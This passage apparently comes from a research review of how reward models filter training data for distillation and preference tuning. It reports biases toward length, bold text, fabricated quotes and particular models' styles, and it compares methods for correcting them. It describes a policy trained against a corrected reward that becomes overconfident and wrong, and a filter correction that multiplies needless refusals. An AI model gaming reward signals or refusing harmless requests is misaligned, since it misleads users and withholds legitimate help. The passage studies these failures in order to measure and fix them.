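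Two details limit that result. The filtered datasets were smaller, so having fewer examples may have held the student back. Also, all of the roughly 583,000 "unfiltered" answers had already passed a rule-based check and an LLM judge. The experiment therefore shows only that filtering beyond those checks did not help; the checks themselves may have been useful. Neither of the added filters was a reward model.

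Both projects gained more from other choices. In OpenMMReasoner, raising the number of verified answers per question from one to eight improved the average from 50.5 to 55.2. In OpenThoughts, selecting questions beat choosing them at random by about 4 points for mathematics and 6 for programming. The selection kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult or those that drew the longest answers from a language model. Switching the teacher from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B, which is weaker on several of the benchmarks, added another 2.6 points for mathematics and 1.9 for programming.

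### Using reward scores to discard prompts

The most favourable results for reward-model filtering also come from choosing prompts. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). They argue that a vague or broken prompt tends to produce responses that vary widely in quality, including some very poor ones.

They had Llama 3.1 8B write 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. ArmoRM scored the responses, and the researchers paired the best with the worst for DPO. They kept a prompt only if its worst response was in the higher-scoring half of all the worst responses and in the longer half, and if the gap between best and worst was in the smaller half. That left 4,538 prompts. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B:

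| Student | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| 8B, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| 70B, unfiltered | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| 70B, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users, which an LLM judge grades with the help of checklists.

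These gains are much larger than the gain from best-of-5 selection, and extra data can't explain them, since the filtered sets are smaller. RIP also beat unfiltered data at every dataset size the researchers tried. Asking a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to judge the prompts directly gave length-controlled win rates of only 45.5 and 47.4. The 8B student's gain didn't come from longer answers, since its AlpacaEval answers became about 4% shorter on average.

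It is less clear how much ArmoRM's scores contribute, because RIP also sets a minimum length for the worst response. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, the best version of the filter used only that length rule and still raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2 to 34.6. When an LLM judge replaced ArmoRM on the WildChat data, RIP's gain was smaller, with the win rate rising from 40.1 to 44.3.

On WildChat, the researchers also tested each rule separately. Selecting prompts by the worst response's score worked better than selecting them by that response's length or by the gap, and combining all three rules worked best. ArmoRM's scores therefore probably contributed, but ArmoRM also graded the students in that test, which favors selection by its own scores.

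RIP may also remove prompts that a developer wants to keep. About 12% of the unfiltered prompts led GPT-4 to refuse at least once in three attempts, and the filter removed all of them. Yu and colleagues point out that refusals tend to be short and score poorly. They present the removal of unsafe prompts as a benefit, but it also leaves no examples of how to handle such requests. They did not test the students' safety.

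*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested RIP on new questions that language models had written, in some cases after reasoning about what makes a good one. For mathematics and science, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score several answers to each question, then kept or dropped the question based on the lowest score.

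The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained with reinforcement learning, with a program checking its final answers. Every dataset had 893 questions. Filtering with RIP raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.2% for questions written without prior reasoning, and from 50.9% to about 53% for questions written with it. Because the datasets were the same size and the answers could be checked, this is better evidence than a chat benchmark could provide. But for questions written with prior reasoning, a method with no reward model did best, reaching 54.2%. It kept a question only if the answer its author gave matched the most common answer from repeated attempts.

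The researchers also changed how RIP works for general chat. Using one score threshold for all prompts shifted the mix of topics, as selecting responses from a single pool can do. They therefore generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples and kept the highest-scoring one.

A prompt can be useful for training even if the answers to it get low reward scores. Kessler and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student learned more from grade-school maths problems when they favoured those on which its own answers scored low. RIP, by contrast, discards prompts with low-scoring answers. The two results are compatible if low scores have different causes in the two datasets. A poor answer to a clear maths problem suggests that the student has something to learn, but if the prompt is a fragment of someone's film script, a poor answer suggests that nobody could tell what the writer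 wanted. A developer would need to read some of the low-scoring prompts before deciding whether to favour or discard them.

### When the judge and the filter share tastes

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench all use LLM judges to grade students. If the judge and the reward model both give higher scores for some feature of style, filtering can raise the student's grade without making its answers more useful to people. ArmoRM's scores are especially likely to match GPT-4's, because ArmoRM learned five of its 19 ratings from GPT-4's grades.

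The chat experiments in *CoT-Self-Instruct* show how much the choice of judge can matter. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs in each case, with and without RIP. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene, both to filter prompts and to choose the pairs. Two versions of GPT-4 then graded the students. The table gives the change in win rate from adding RIP, in percentage points:

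| Source of prompts | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (WildChat) | +8.5 | +1.5 | +6.4 | −0.9 |
| Model, without reasoning | +2.3 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +0.3 |
| Model, with reasoning | +4.7 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |

The average gain is 4.0 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and less than 0.2 with GPT-4o. A large improvement in quality should raise the scores from both judges, but most of the gain disappears with GPT-4o, the newer one. GPT-4o's scores may not reflect some real improvements. The AlpacaEval figures are all length-controlled, so a simple preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the difference.

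Length control fits a statistical model of how the judge's choices depend on the difference in length between the student's answer and the baseline's, then estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. This removes much of the advantage a student gains just by writing more, so filters with different length biases can be compared more fairly.

Length control doesn't correct for headings, bullet points, a confident tone or resemblance to the judge's own writing. It also doesn't distinguish useful extra length from padding. If a filter teaches a student to include a necessary warning, the correction may remove part of the credit for it because the answer is longer. The averages that Xu and colleagues report include Arena-Hard scores without length control, so length bias can affect half of each student's result in their best-of-5 experiment.

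Their results for GPT-4 as a teacher show how hard these figures are to interpret. The 4B student trained on GPT-4's answers had an ordinary win rate of 5.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 10% to 21% with six open teachers. They suggest that the judge scored this student lower because its answers were shorter. But its length-controlled win rate was also the lowest, at 6.6% against 9.5% to 19.2%. Either length was not the main reason for the low win rates, or the length correction left much of the effect in place.

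Human grades would be the most direct check, if the graders don't know which filter was used for each student. A cheaper option is to use several judges from different developers and report whether they agree. For tasks with known answers, a checker avoids the problem.

### Choosing responses that suit the student

Several recent papers select responses that the student can easily predict, rather than using learned quality scores. GRAPE, the starting point for *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, uses the student before training to calculate the probability of every response in the pool, then keeps the most probable response to each prompt. Because this probability doesn't measure quality, developers often remove wrong answers first.

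The evidence for this approach is promising but uneven. Tiwari and colleagues trained students on the same prompts with either a random response or the one to which the teacher assigned the highest probability. The highest-probability responses produced better students on average with both mathematics teachers. The researchers argue that responses that are likely under the teacher also tend to be likely under the student. For Gemma 2 2B, the student least similar to the teachers, GRAPE outperformed their own two-stage method by 4.7 points with one teacher and 1.1 with the other. GRAPE takes more compute, however, because each new student has to score the whole pool of responses.

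*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) found that selecting solutions by student probability can help or hurt, depending on how that probability is calculated. The experiment pooled correct solutions from several teachers and kept one for each of 817 prompts. For a 32-billion-parameter student, choosing the solution with the highest overall probability gave worse results than choosing at random. Calculating the probability of each step from only the few steps before it worked much better. Students trained on solutions chosen this way beat those trained on random selections (65.1% average accuracy) and those trained on all the responses from the best single teacher (71.9%).

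The same idea can guide the choice of teacher. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) finds that a more accurate teacher does not consistently produce a more accurate student, and proposes choosing among verified answers by how much the student would have to change to learn them. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) picks the teacher whose responses have the lowest average loss on their early tokens, which avoids generating every response in full. But *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the teacher closest to the student is not necessarily the best one. A more elaborate measure in that paper always chose the smallest teacher.

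These experiments compare selecting responses by student fit with selecting them at random, or compare one measure of fit with another. They don't show whether responses that fit the student are better training data than responses a reward model prefers.

*CoT-Self-Instruct* comes closer to a direct test of reward-model selection on checkable tasks, though in reinforcement learning, where the chosen response supplies only the final answer that the program treats as correct. Yu and colleagues used the answer from a single response, the most common answer among several responses, or the answer from the response that the reward model scored highest. The reward model clearly helped with 5,000 questions that a model had written without prior reasoning, where average accuracy was 49.5%, 49.3% and 52.2%, respectively. It did not help with 5,000 questions written after reasoning, where average accuracy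 was 53.4%, 53.6% and 53.2%.

A fuller comparison for distillation would start with one pool of, say, eight responses per prompt. The researcher would build three equal-sized datasets from it, choosing responses at random for the first, by reward score for the second and by student fit for the third. A fourth dataset would drop only the lowest-scoring response to each prompt and choose at random from the rest, to test whether that gives most of the benefit. Each dataset would need several training runs, because Xu and colleagues found that runs differed by more than the gain they were trying to measure.

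## Tests for length, formatting and model-style bias, and attempts to correct it

Training student models on filtered data shows whether the filter helped, but not which features it selected for. Researchers can identify those features using only the reward model. They change the form of a response while keeping its correctness fixed, then check whether the score changes.

A common test pairs a right answer with a wrong one, then rewrites the right answer to be longer or more polished. A reward model that scores only content should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often before and after the rewrite. If its accuracy rises, the model is rewarding the added length or polish, and if its accuracy falls, the model is penalising it. A correlation between length and score can't show this, because longer responses often contain more useful material.

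### From rewarding length to penalising it

The best-known of these biases is length. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. According to *Patterning in Practice*, which cites these figures, reward models trained on such data amplified this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

Best-of-N selection can further amplify a reward model's length bias. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two responses 60% of the time, and length is the only difference the reward model can detect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting model scores the longer response log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the filter keeps the longer response every time, even though labellers preferred it only 60% of the time.

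Fein and colleagues tested whether the problem persists in five reward models: three Skywork V2 models with 0.6 or 8 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and a much older model from the OpenAssistant project. The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers drew one correct and one incorrect solution from these attempts. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same Llama model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times as long with the same answer, and these longer versions averaged 477 words.

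The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Ai2, 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |

The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the two solutions were about the same length, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions reflects their length rather than their correctness. In contrast, padding a correct solution lowered the four newer models' accuracy by 8 to 25 points, and the Ai2 model scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one in 44% of cases.

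Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for long responses. Some of the drop could be justified, though, because a fairly small language model wrote the verbose versions and may have added mistakes or clumsy steps that a good reward model should penalize.

The newer models don't always penalise length. Fein and colleagues also had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write 64 ordinary responses to each of several hundred chat prompts. The within-prompt correlation between score and length was slightly positive for all three Skywork V2 models, at 0.07 to 0.13, and slightly negative for the Ai2 model, at −0.06. When the Llama model answered maths problems in the same way, all four correlations were within 0.03 of zero.

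The V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B gives slightly higher scores to longer answers to chat prompts but lower scores to padded maths solutions, so a single figure can't describe a reward model's length bias. The penalty will probably matter most when a pool mixes concise and wordy responses, for example because they come from different teachers.

### What each error does to a filtered dataset

Suppose half of a teacher's correct solutions are concise and half are verbose, and each competes with one wrong solution of ordinary length. If the accuracies above carry over, a best-of-2 filter would produce these datasets:

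| Reward model | Wrong solutions kept | Verbose share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAssistant | 33% | 63% |
| Ai2, 8B | 31% | 41% |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 47% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 22% | 46% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 27% | 46% |

The OpenAssistant and Ai2 filters let through almost the same share of wrong solutions, but they skew solution length in opposite directions. Training data filtered by OpenAssistant's model would contain too much padding, while data filtered by Ai2's would contain too few full explanations and more wrong answers to the problems that the teacher had explained at length.

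The second error is harder to notice because a developer watching for length bias will probably look for a rise in average length, and may take a drop as a sign that the filter is working.

The OpenAssistant filter would do far worse if the teacher's wrong answers were longer than its correct ones. Fein and colleagues did not test that case, but if length alone determines the filter's scores, it would keep the wrong answer about 84% of the time.

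### Bold text, lists and other formatting

RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used for Skywork V2, tests length and formatting together. It includes each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in the normal comparisons, and the less elaborate style in the hard comparisons.

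The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model from *Patterning in Practice* was right in 87.6% of the easy comparisons, 70.6% of the normal ones and 42.4% of the hard ones. The underlying content is the same in each group, so the 45-point drop from easy to hard comes from the change in style. The effect varies greatly by subject. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 88.7% on easy comparisons to 21.4% on hard ones, but for harmful requests that a model should refuse, it fell only from 99.1% to 96.9%.

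RM-Bench doesn't show how much of this comes from length and how much from formatting. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, counted several features separately. They used each reward model to form best-and-worst pairs from five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The table shows how often the chosen response had more of each feature, leaving out ties:

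| Feature | FsfairX | GRM, 2B | INF-ORM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| Paragraph breaks | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Share of words that also appear in the prompt | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| Exclamation marks | 52% | 68% | 65% |
| Bold text | 67% | 65% | 67% |

The 70-billion-parameter model, which led RewardBench at the time, was almost neutral on length but chose the response with more bold text two times out of three. It would have passed a check for length bias alone. These figures don't control for quality, however, and better responses may use more bold text.

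An invented example from the same paper does separate the two. It pairs a short, correct explanation of why leaves change colour with a long, heavily bolded one that attributes the change to a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false explanation slightly higher, at −3.031 compared with −3.047.

The table omits ArmoRM but includes FsfairX, the reward model that ArmoRM extends. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, ArmoRM scores 55.8% and FsfairX scores 49.8%. ArmoRM's built-in verbosity penalty may explain part of the difference, but it has no similar penalty for bold text or lists.

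Shinoda and colleagues also cite Xuanchang Zhang and others, who found that lists, links and emoji shift reward models' choices. Filtering can amplify such a preference, as when emoji spread through an early training run by Dong and colleagues.

Reward models can also give higher scores to odder features. Lamparth and colleagues describe another team's audit of the Skywork V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The audit tested 17 features by comparing the scores of rewrites that kept the length the same. It found 10 that raised the reward model's score but that a strong LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and a fabricated quotation from a named official.

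The order of options in a question can also affect the score. Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in the prompt and moved the correct one from first place to last, without changing the response. On grade-school maths, this changed the accuracy of the V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B by 24 points and the Ai2 model's by 18, compared with only 2 and 3 points on a test of general knowledge. The newer models were more accurate when the correct option came first, so a developer who filters answers to multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options.

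### Resemblance to a particular model's writing

Reward models learn mostly from text that language models wrote, so they may favour the style of particular models. Fein and colleagues measured this with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

Their measure starts with how predictable a response is to one of these models. They add up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the response's tokens, then divide by the response's size in bytes. Plain, common phrasing is predictable to every model, so they subtract the median figure for the other nine:

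resemblance to model m = (log probability per byte under m) − (median log probability per byte under the other nine)

A response's resemblance to a model is its average log-probability per byte under that model minus the median under the other models. If a response averages −0.50 under Qwen2.5-7B and the median for the others is −0.60, its resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B is 0.10, so it is more typical of that model than of the rest. Fein and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between resemblance and reward across 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts.

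| Reward model | Average correlation, ignoring sign | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.10 | 0.18 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Ai2, 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

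The average correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in reward that is associated with resemblance. That share is about 1% for a typical pairing of reward model and language model, but 14% for the largest correlation in the table.

Reward models don't simply favour responses that resemble the model they were built on. The correlation between score and resemblance to the base model was only 0.06 for the V2 model built on Qwen3-8B and −0.05 for the one built on Qwen3-0.6B.

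This is weaker evidence of bias than the maths test because it does not hold quality fixed. Responses that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's may be better on average than those that resemble Llama 2's, in which case a good reward model would produce some of the same correlations. But quality can't explain all of them, because two reward models produce correlations of opposite sign on the same responses. The OpenAssistant model's scores have a correlation of 0.16 with resemblance to Llama 2 7B's responses, while the scores of the V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B have a correlation of −0.21.

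The bias matters most for filtering when a developer pools responses from several teachers. If the correlations in the table also held among responses to the same prompt, best-of-5 would shift the data towards Qwen2.5-7B's style by 0.43 standard deviations at the largest correlation, but by only 0.12 at a typical correlation of 0.10. The bias could also distort the results when a developer chooses a teacher by comparing average rewards.

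### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction is a fixed length penalty. Shinoda and colleagues tested one that subtracts 0.001 points per character, so a 2,000-character response loses 2 points. They also tested a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which scores many responses, fits a smooth curve of average score against length, and subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

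These are the accuracies on RM-Bench:

| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Calibration | 69.5 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |

Some of the original accuracy on easy pairs came from style, so losing it is not necessarily a cost of these methods, although Shinoda and colleagues treat it as one. An unbiased reward model would be equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, and by that standard calibration worked almost perfectly for GRM. For FsfairX, it reversed the bias, making the model 20 points more accurate when the right response had the plainer style. FsfairX's overall accuracy was 71.3% before and after calibration, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed both the original bias and its reversal.

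The fixed penalty can also overcorrect. In the preference data, it reduced the share of pairs in which GRM chose the longer response from 55% to 26%, and the share for FsfairX from 63% to 41%. The right penalty depends on a reward model's score scale and initial bias, so one value can't suit both models.

Calibration has a further problem for best-of-N selection, which compares responses to the same prompt, because it fits one curve to responses from many prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' tests, with 64 responses to each chat prompt. Ignoring sign, the average correlation between score and length across the pooled responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest V2 model, it went from 0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for longer responses became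 a stronger preference for shorter ones.

In maths, the same method pushed all four newer models towards longer responses instead. The accuracy of the answers that the Ai2 model selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Removing a length direction from the model's activations

Fein and colleagues' own correction works inside the reward model. Just before the final layer, a reward model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The method has three steps:

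1. Collect long and short responses to the same prompts, and record h for each.
2. Subtract the average h of the short responses from the average h of the long ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, along which long and short responses differ.
3. When scoring a new response, remove the part of h that lies along p:

h_corrected = h − (p · h) × p

If the final layer computes the score as w · h, the correction subtracts (p · h) × (w · p) from it. The term p · h measures how long the response is according to the model's internal representation, and w · p measures how much the score rises with that length. Suppose w · p is 0.5. A response with p · h = 4 then loses 2 points, and one with p · h = 1 loses 0.5. If the model penalises length, w · p is negative and the same formula adds more points to the longer response. The method can therefore correct a bias in either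 direction without the developer knowing which one the model has.

On the maths test, it nearly closed the gap for several models without lowering accuracy on concise solutions much:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Ai2, 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
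| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |

The OpenAssistant model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about chance, as it should for a model that can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The five models' average score on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3.

Best-of-64 selection is a more realistic test. For chat, Fein and colleagues computed the direction from 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others. The average within-prompt correlation between score and length, ignoring sign, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In GPT-4-based judging with length control, the new selections narrowly beat the old ones for four of the models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The correction made the Ai2 model's selections worse by this measure, with a win rate of 46.2%, even though its length correlation moved closer to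 zero.

In maths, the average correlation with length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole improvement came from the old OpenAssistant model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. Removing the length direction therefore made the newer models' filters more neutral but not more accurate. There was little to gain because their scores already had almost no correlation with length on these problems.

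Fein and colleagues did not offer a similar fix for model-style bias, which they consider too entangled with content. The evidence that one direction can't capture this bias is mixed. When they removed a single style-related direction, a simple classifier's ability to detect style from h fell almost to chance in four of the five reward models. That doesn't show the remaining scores would be fair or accurate.

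### Editing neurons linked to several biases

CIRM, a method from Shinoda and colleagues, tries to correct five biases together: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. It does this by editing individual neurons throughout the reward model.

CIRM runs 500 RewardBench examples through the reward model, correlates each neuron's output with each of the five features, and selects the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the output of these neurons with their median value from the 500 examples. Those neurons then have the same output for every response, so they can't directly cause differences in score. A search on the same examples set the number of neurons to edit, which was 1.7% of the total in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. Most were in the early layers,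 which suggests that the models detect these features before they do much processing of meaning.

CIRM changed the bias much less than the length corrections did. With CIRM, GRM's gap between easy and hard pairs on RM-Bench shrank from 41.0 to 38.6 points, while FsfairX's grew from 38.6 to 39.9. In the preference data, the share of pairs in which GRM chose the response with more exclamation marks fell from 68% to 62%, but its preference for bold text hardly changed. FsfairX's preferences stayed about the same or became slightly stronger.

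Shinoda and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the resulting pairs. The table shows its win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Correction | GRM, length-controlled | GRM, ordinary | FsfairX, length-controlled | FsfairX, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 47.5 | 37.8 | 49.7 |
| Length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| Calibration | 39.8 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 47.1 |
| CIRM | 41.9 | 50.1 | 39.5 | 51.2 |

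CIRM improved both measures with both reward models, whereas the length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate most but lowered the ordinary one. With FsfairX, the pairs were no less biased after CIRM on most of the five features, so reduced bias can't easily explain CIRM's gain. The researchers don't report repeated runs, and gains of 1 or 2 points could be noise. With Gemma 2 9B as the student and GRM as the scorer, CIRM made almost no difference.

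### Reweighting the training pairs

*Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, corrects the training data instead of the finished model. The researchers started with the Gemma 2 reward model that scored 42.4% on hard pairs and looked for weights for its 74,508 training pairs that would make a retrained model rely less on style.

The researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and recorded how well each one did on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard groups. If the versions that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on the hard group, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The researchers then solved for the smallest set of changes to the training pairs' weights that should make the model do better on the hard group and worse on the easy one. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so the researchers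 swapped the chosen and rejected labels in those pairs. They then retrained the model from the start on the reweighted data.

| RM-Bench subject | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 |
| Programming | 73.0 | 73.2 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 77.3 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 99.8 |
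| Harmless requests that look risky | 96.3 | 52.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 73.6 | 42.4 | 56.6 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, averaged over five training runs, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. In chat, the model became equally accurate whether style favoured the right response or the wrong one, but nothing changed in programming.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that look risky, which should get a helpful answer rather than a refusal. In the easy group, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The longer response rightly wins in these pairs, but a method that corrects for length will tend to give them less weight. A filter with this fault would keep far more needless refusals in a student model's training data.

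A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, reduced the loss on easy pairs to 5.6 points and still raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points. But it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

The new weights mainly countered length. Pairs in which the chosen response was much longer tended to get less weight, and among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no relation to bullet points or headings. But the weights did more than counter length. When the researchers reweighted the pairs by length alone, the model overcorrected and became more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much further.

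The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. They are also modest compared with the 86.5% that the regular Skywork V2 model reached on the hard pairs using better labels. But reweighting needs no new labels, and the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

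A related method, SteerRM, suppresses internal features linked to Markdown while the reward model scores a response, without changing the training data. When its developers used RM-Bench samples to find those features, SteerRM raised the hard accuracy of the first-generation 8-billion-parameter Skywork model by 13.2 points.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

The side effects above fit a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues named reward bias substitution in May 2026. Length, confidence and other features are correlated, so correcting for one can increase selection on the others.

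Their main experiment used reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times:

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
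| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on the trivia questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But with the larger penalty, the model got far more trivia questions wrong while stating more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

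Lamparth and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty adds to the incentive to drop the hedges. They did not directly test whether confidence affected the reward more after the penalty, and they did not count refusals. The experiment also covers only one reward model, one set of prompts and one small language model. Results varied a lot across the four runs with the larger penalty, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy.

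A single round of filtering should usually have a smaller effect than reinforcement learning, which applies the same pressure at every step. For example, suppose an overcorrected filter's scores have a within-prompt correlation of −0.2 with length, length has a correlation of 0.3 with hedging, and hedging is related to the score only through length. The correlation between score and hedging is then −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06, so best-of-16 selection reduces hedging by about 0.11 standard deviations.

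Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can tell whether a correction will help. In their example, the score is the sum of length, another irrelevant feature such as confidence, and true quality, and the correction deletes length from the sum. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β then gives:

change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

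change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

Covariance is positive when two features tend to rise together. These covariances describe the language model's responses before training, not the benchmark's responses. With the same reward model, correction and benchmark scores, removing length from the score improves quality if the language model's longer responses are usually worse, and lowers it if they are usually better.

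In distillation, the teacher takes the place of that language model, so a correction that works for one teacher may do harm with another. A developer can check by running best-of-N selection on the teacher's responses with and without the correction and comparing the two datasets. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, along with an independent measure of quality. None of the 30 published papers they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough of this evidence to show that the correction had worked.

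### When a longer answer really is better

Many of these methods aim for a score that is uncorrelated with length. That target is reasonable when extra words are padding but wrong when they are useful, as with the steps of a proof or the warnings that someone asking about a medicine may need.

The right length also depends on the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in conciseness, formality, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four versions of the prompt, each best answered by a different response. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal response, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a community safety workshop calls for a casual, wordy one.

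The best of 24 reward models and LLM judges picked the fitting response 49.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The Skywork V2 model built on Qwen3-8B scored 49.2%, the one built on Llama-3.1-8B 46.6%, and the first-generation 8-billion-parameter model 42.1%. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so some intended answers may be debatable. Still, the results suggest that reward models often fail to pick the kind of response a prompt asks for.

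Matching responses to prompts depends partly on length, so corrections that erase length information could make a filter worse at it. Zhou and Li did not test corrected models, however.

Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal for their maths test: length should not change the score when correctness stays the same. A developer could apply a similar standard to other tasks with two small tests on the teacher's own responses. The first would add padding to good responses, which should not raise their scores. The second would cut something necessary, such as a step in a proof or a safety warning, which should lower the scores. A reward model that favours short responses would pass the first test but fail the second.

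## Tests of whether reward models prefer agreeable, overconfident or socially biased answers

A filter without length bias can still keep bad answers. It may favour answers that agree with a mistaken user, sound too certain or repeat a stereotype, and it may miss false statements in fluent text. Researchers test for most of these faults the same way they test for length bias, by changing one thing and checking whether the scores change.

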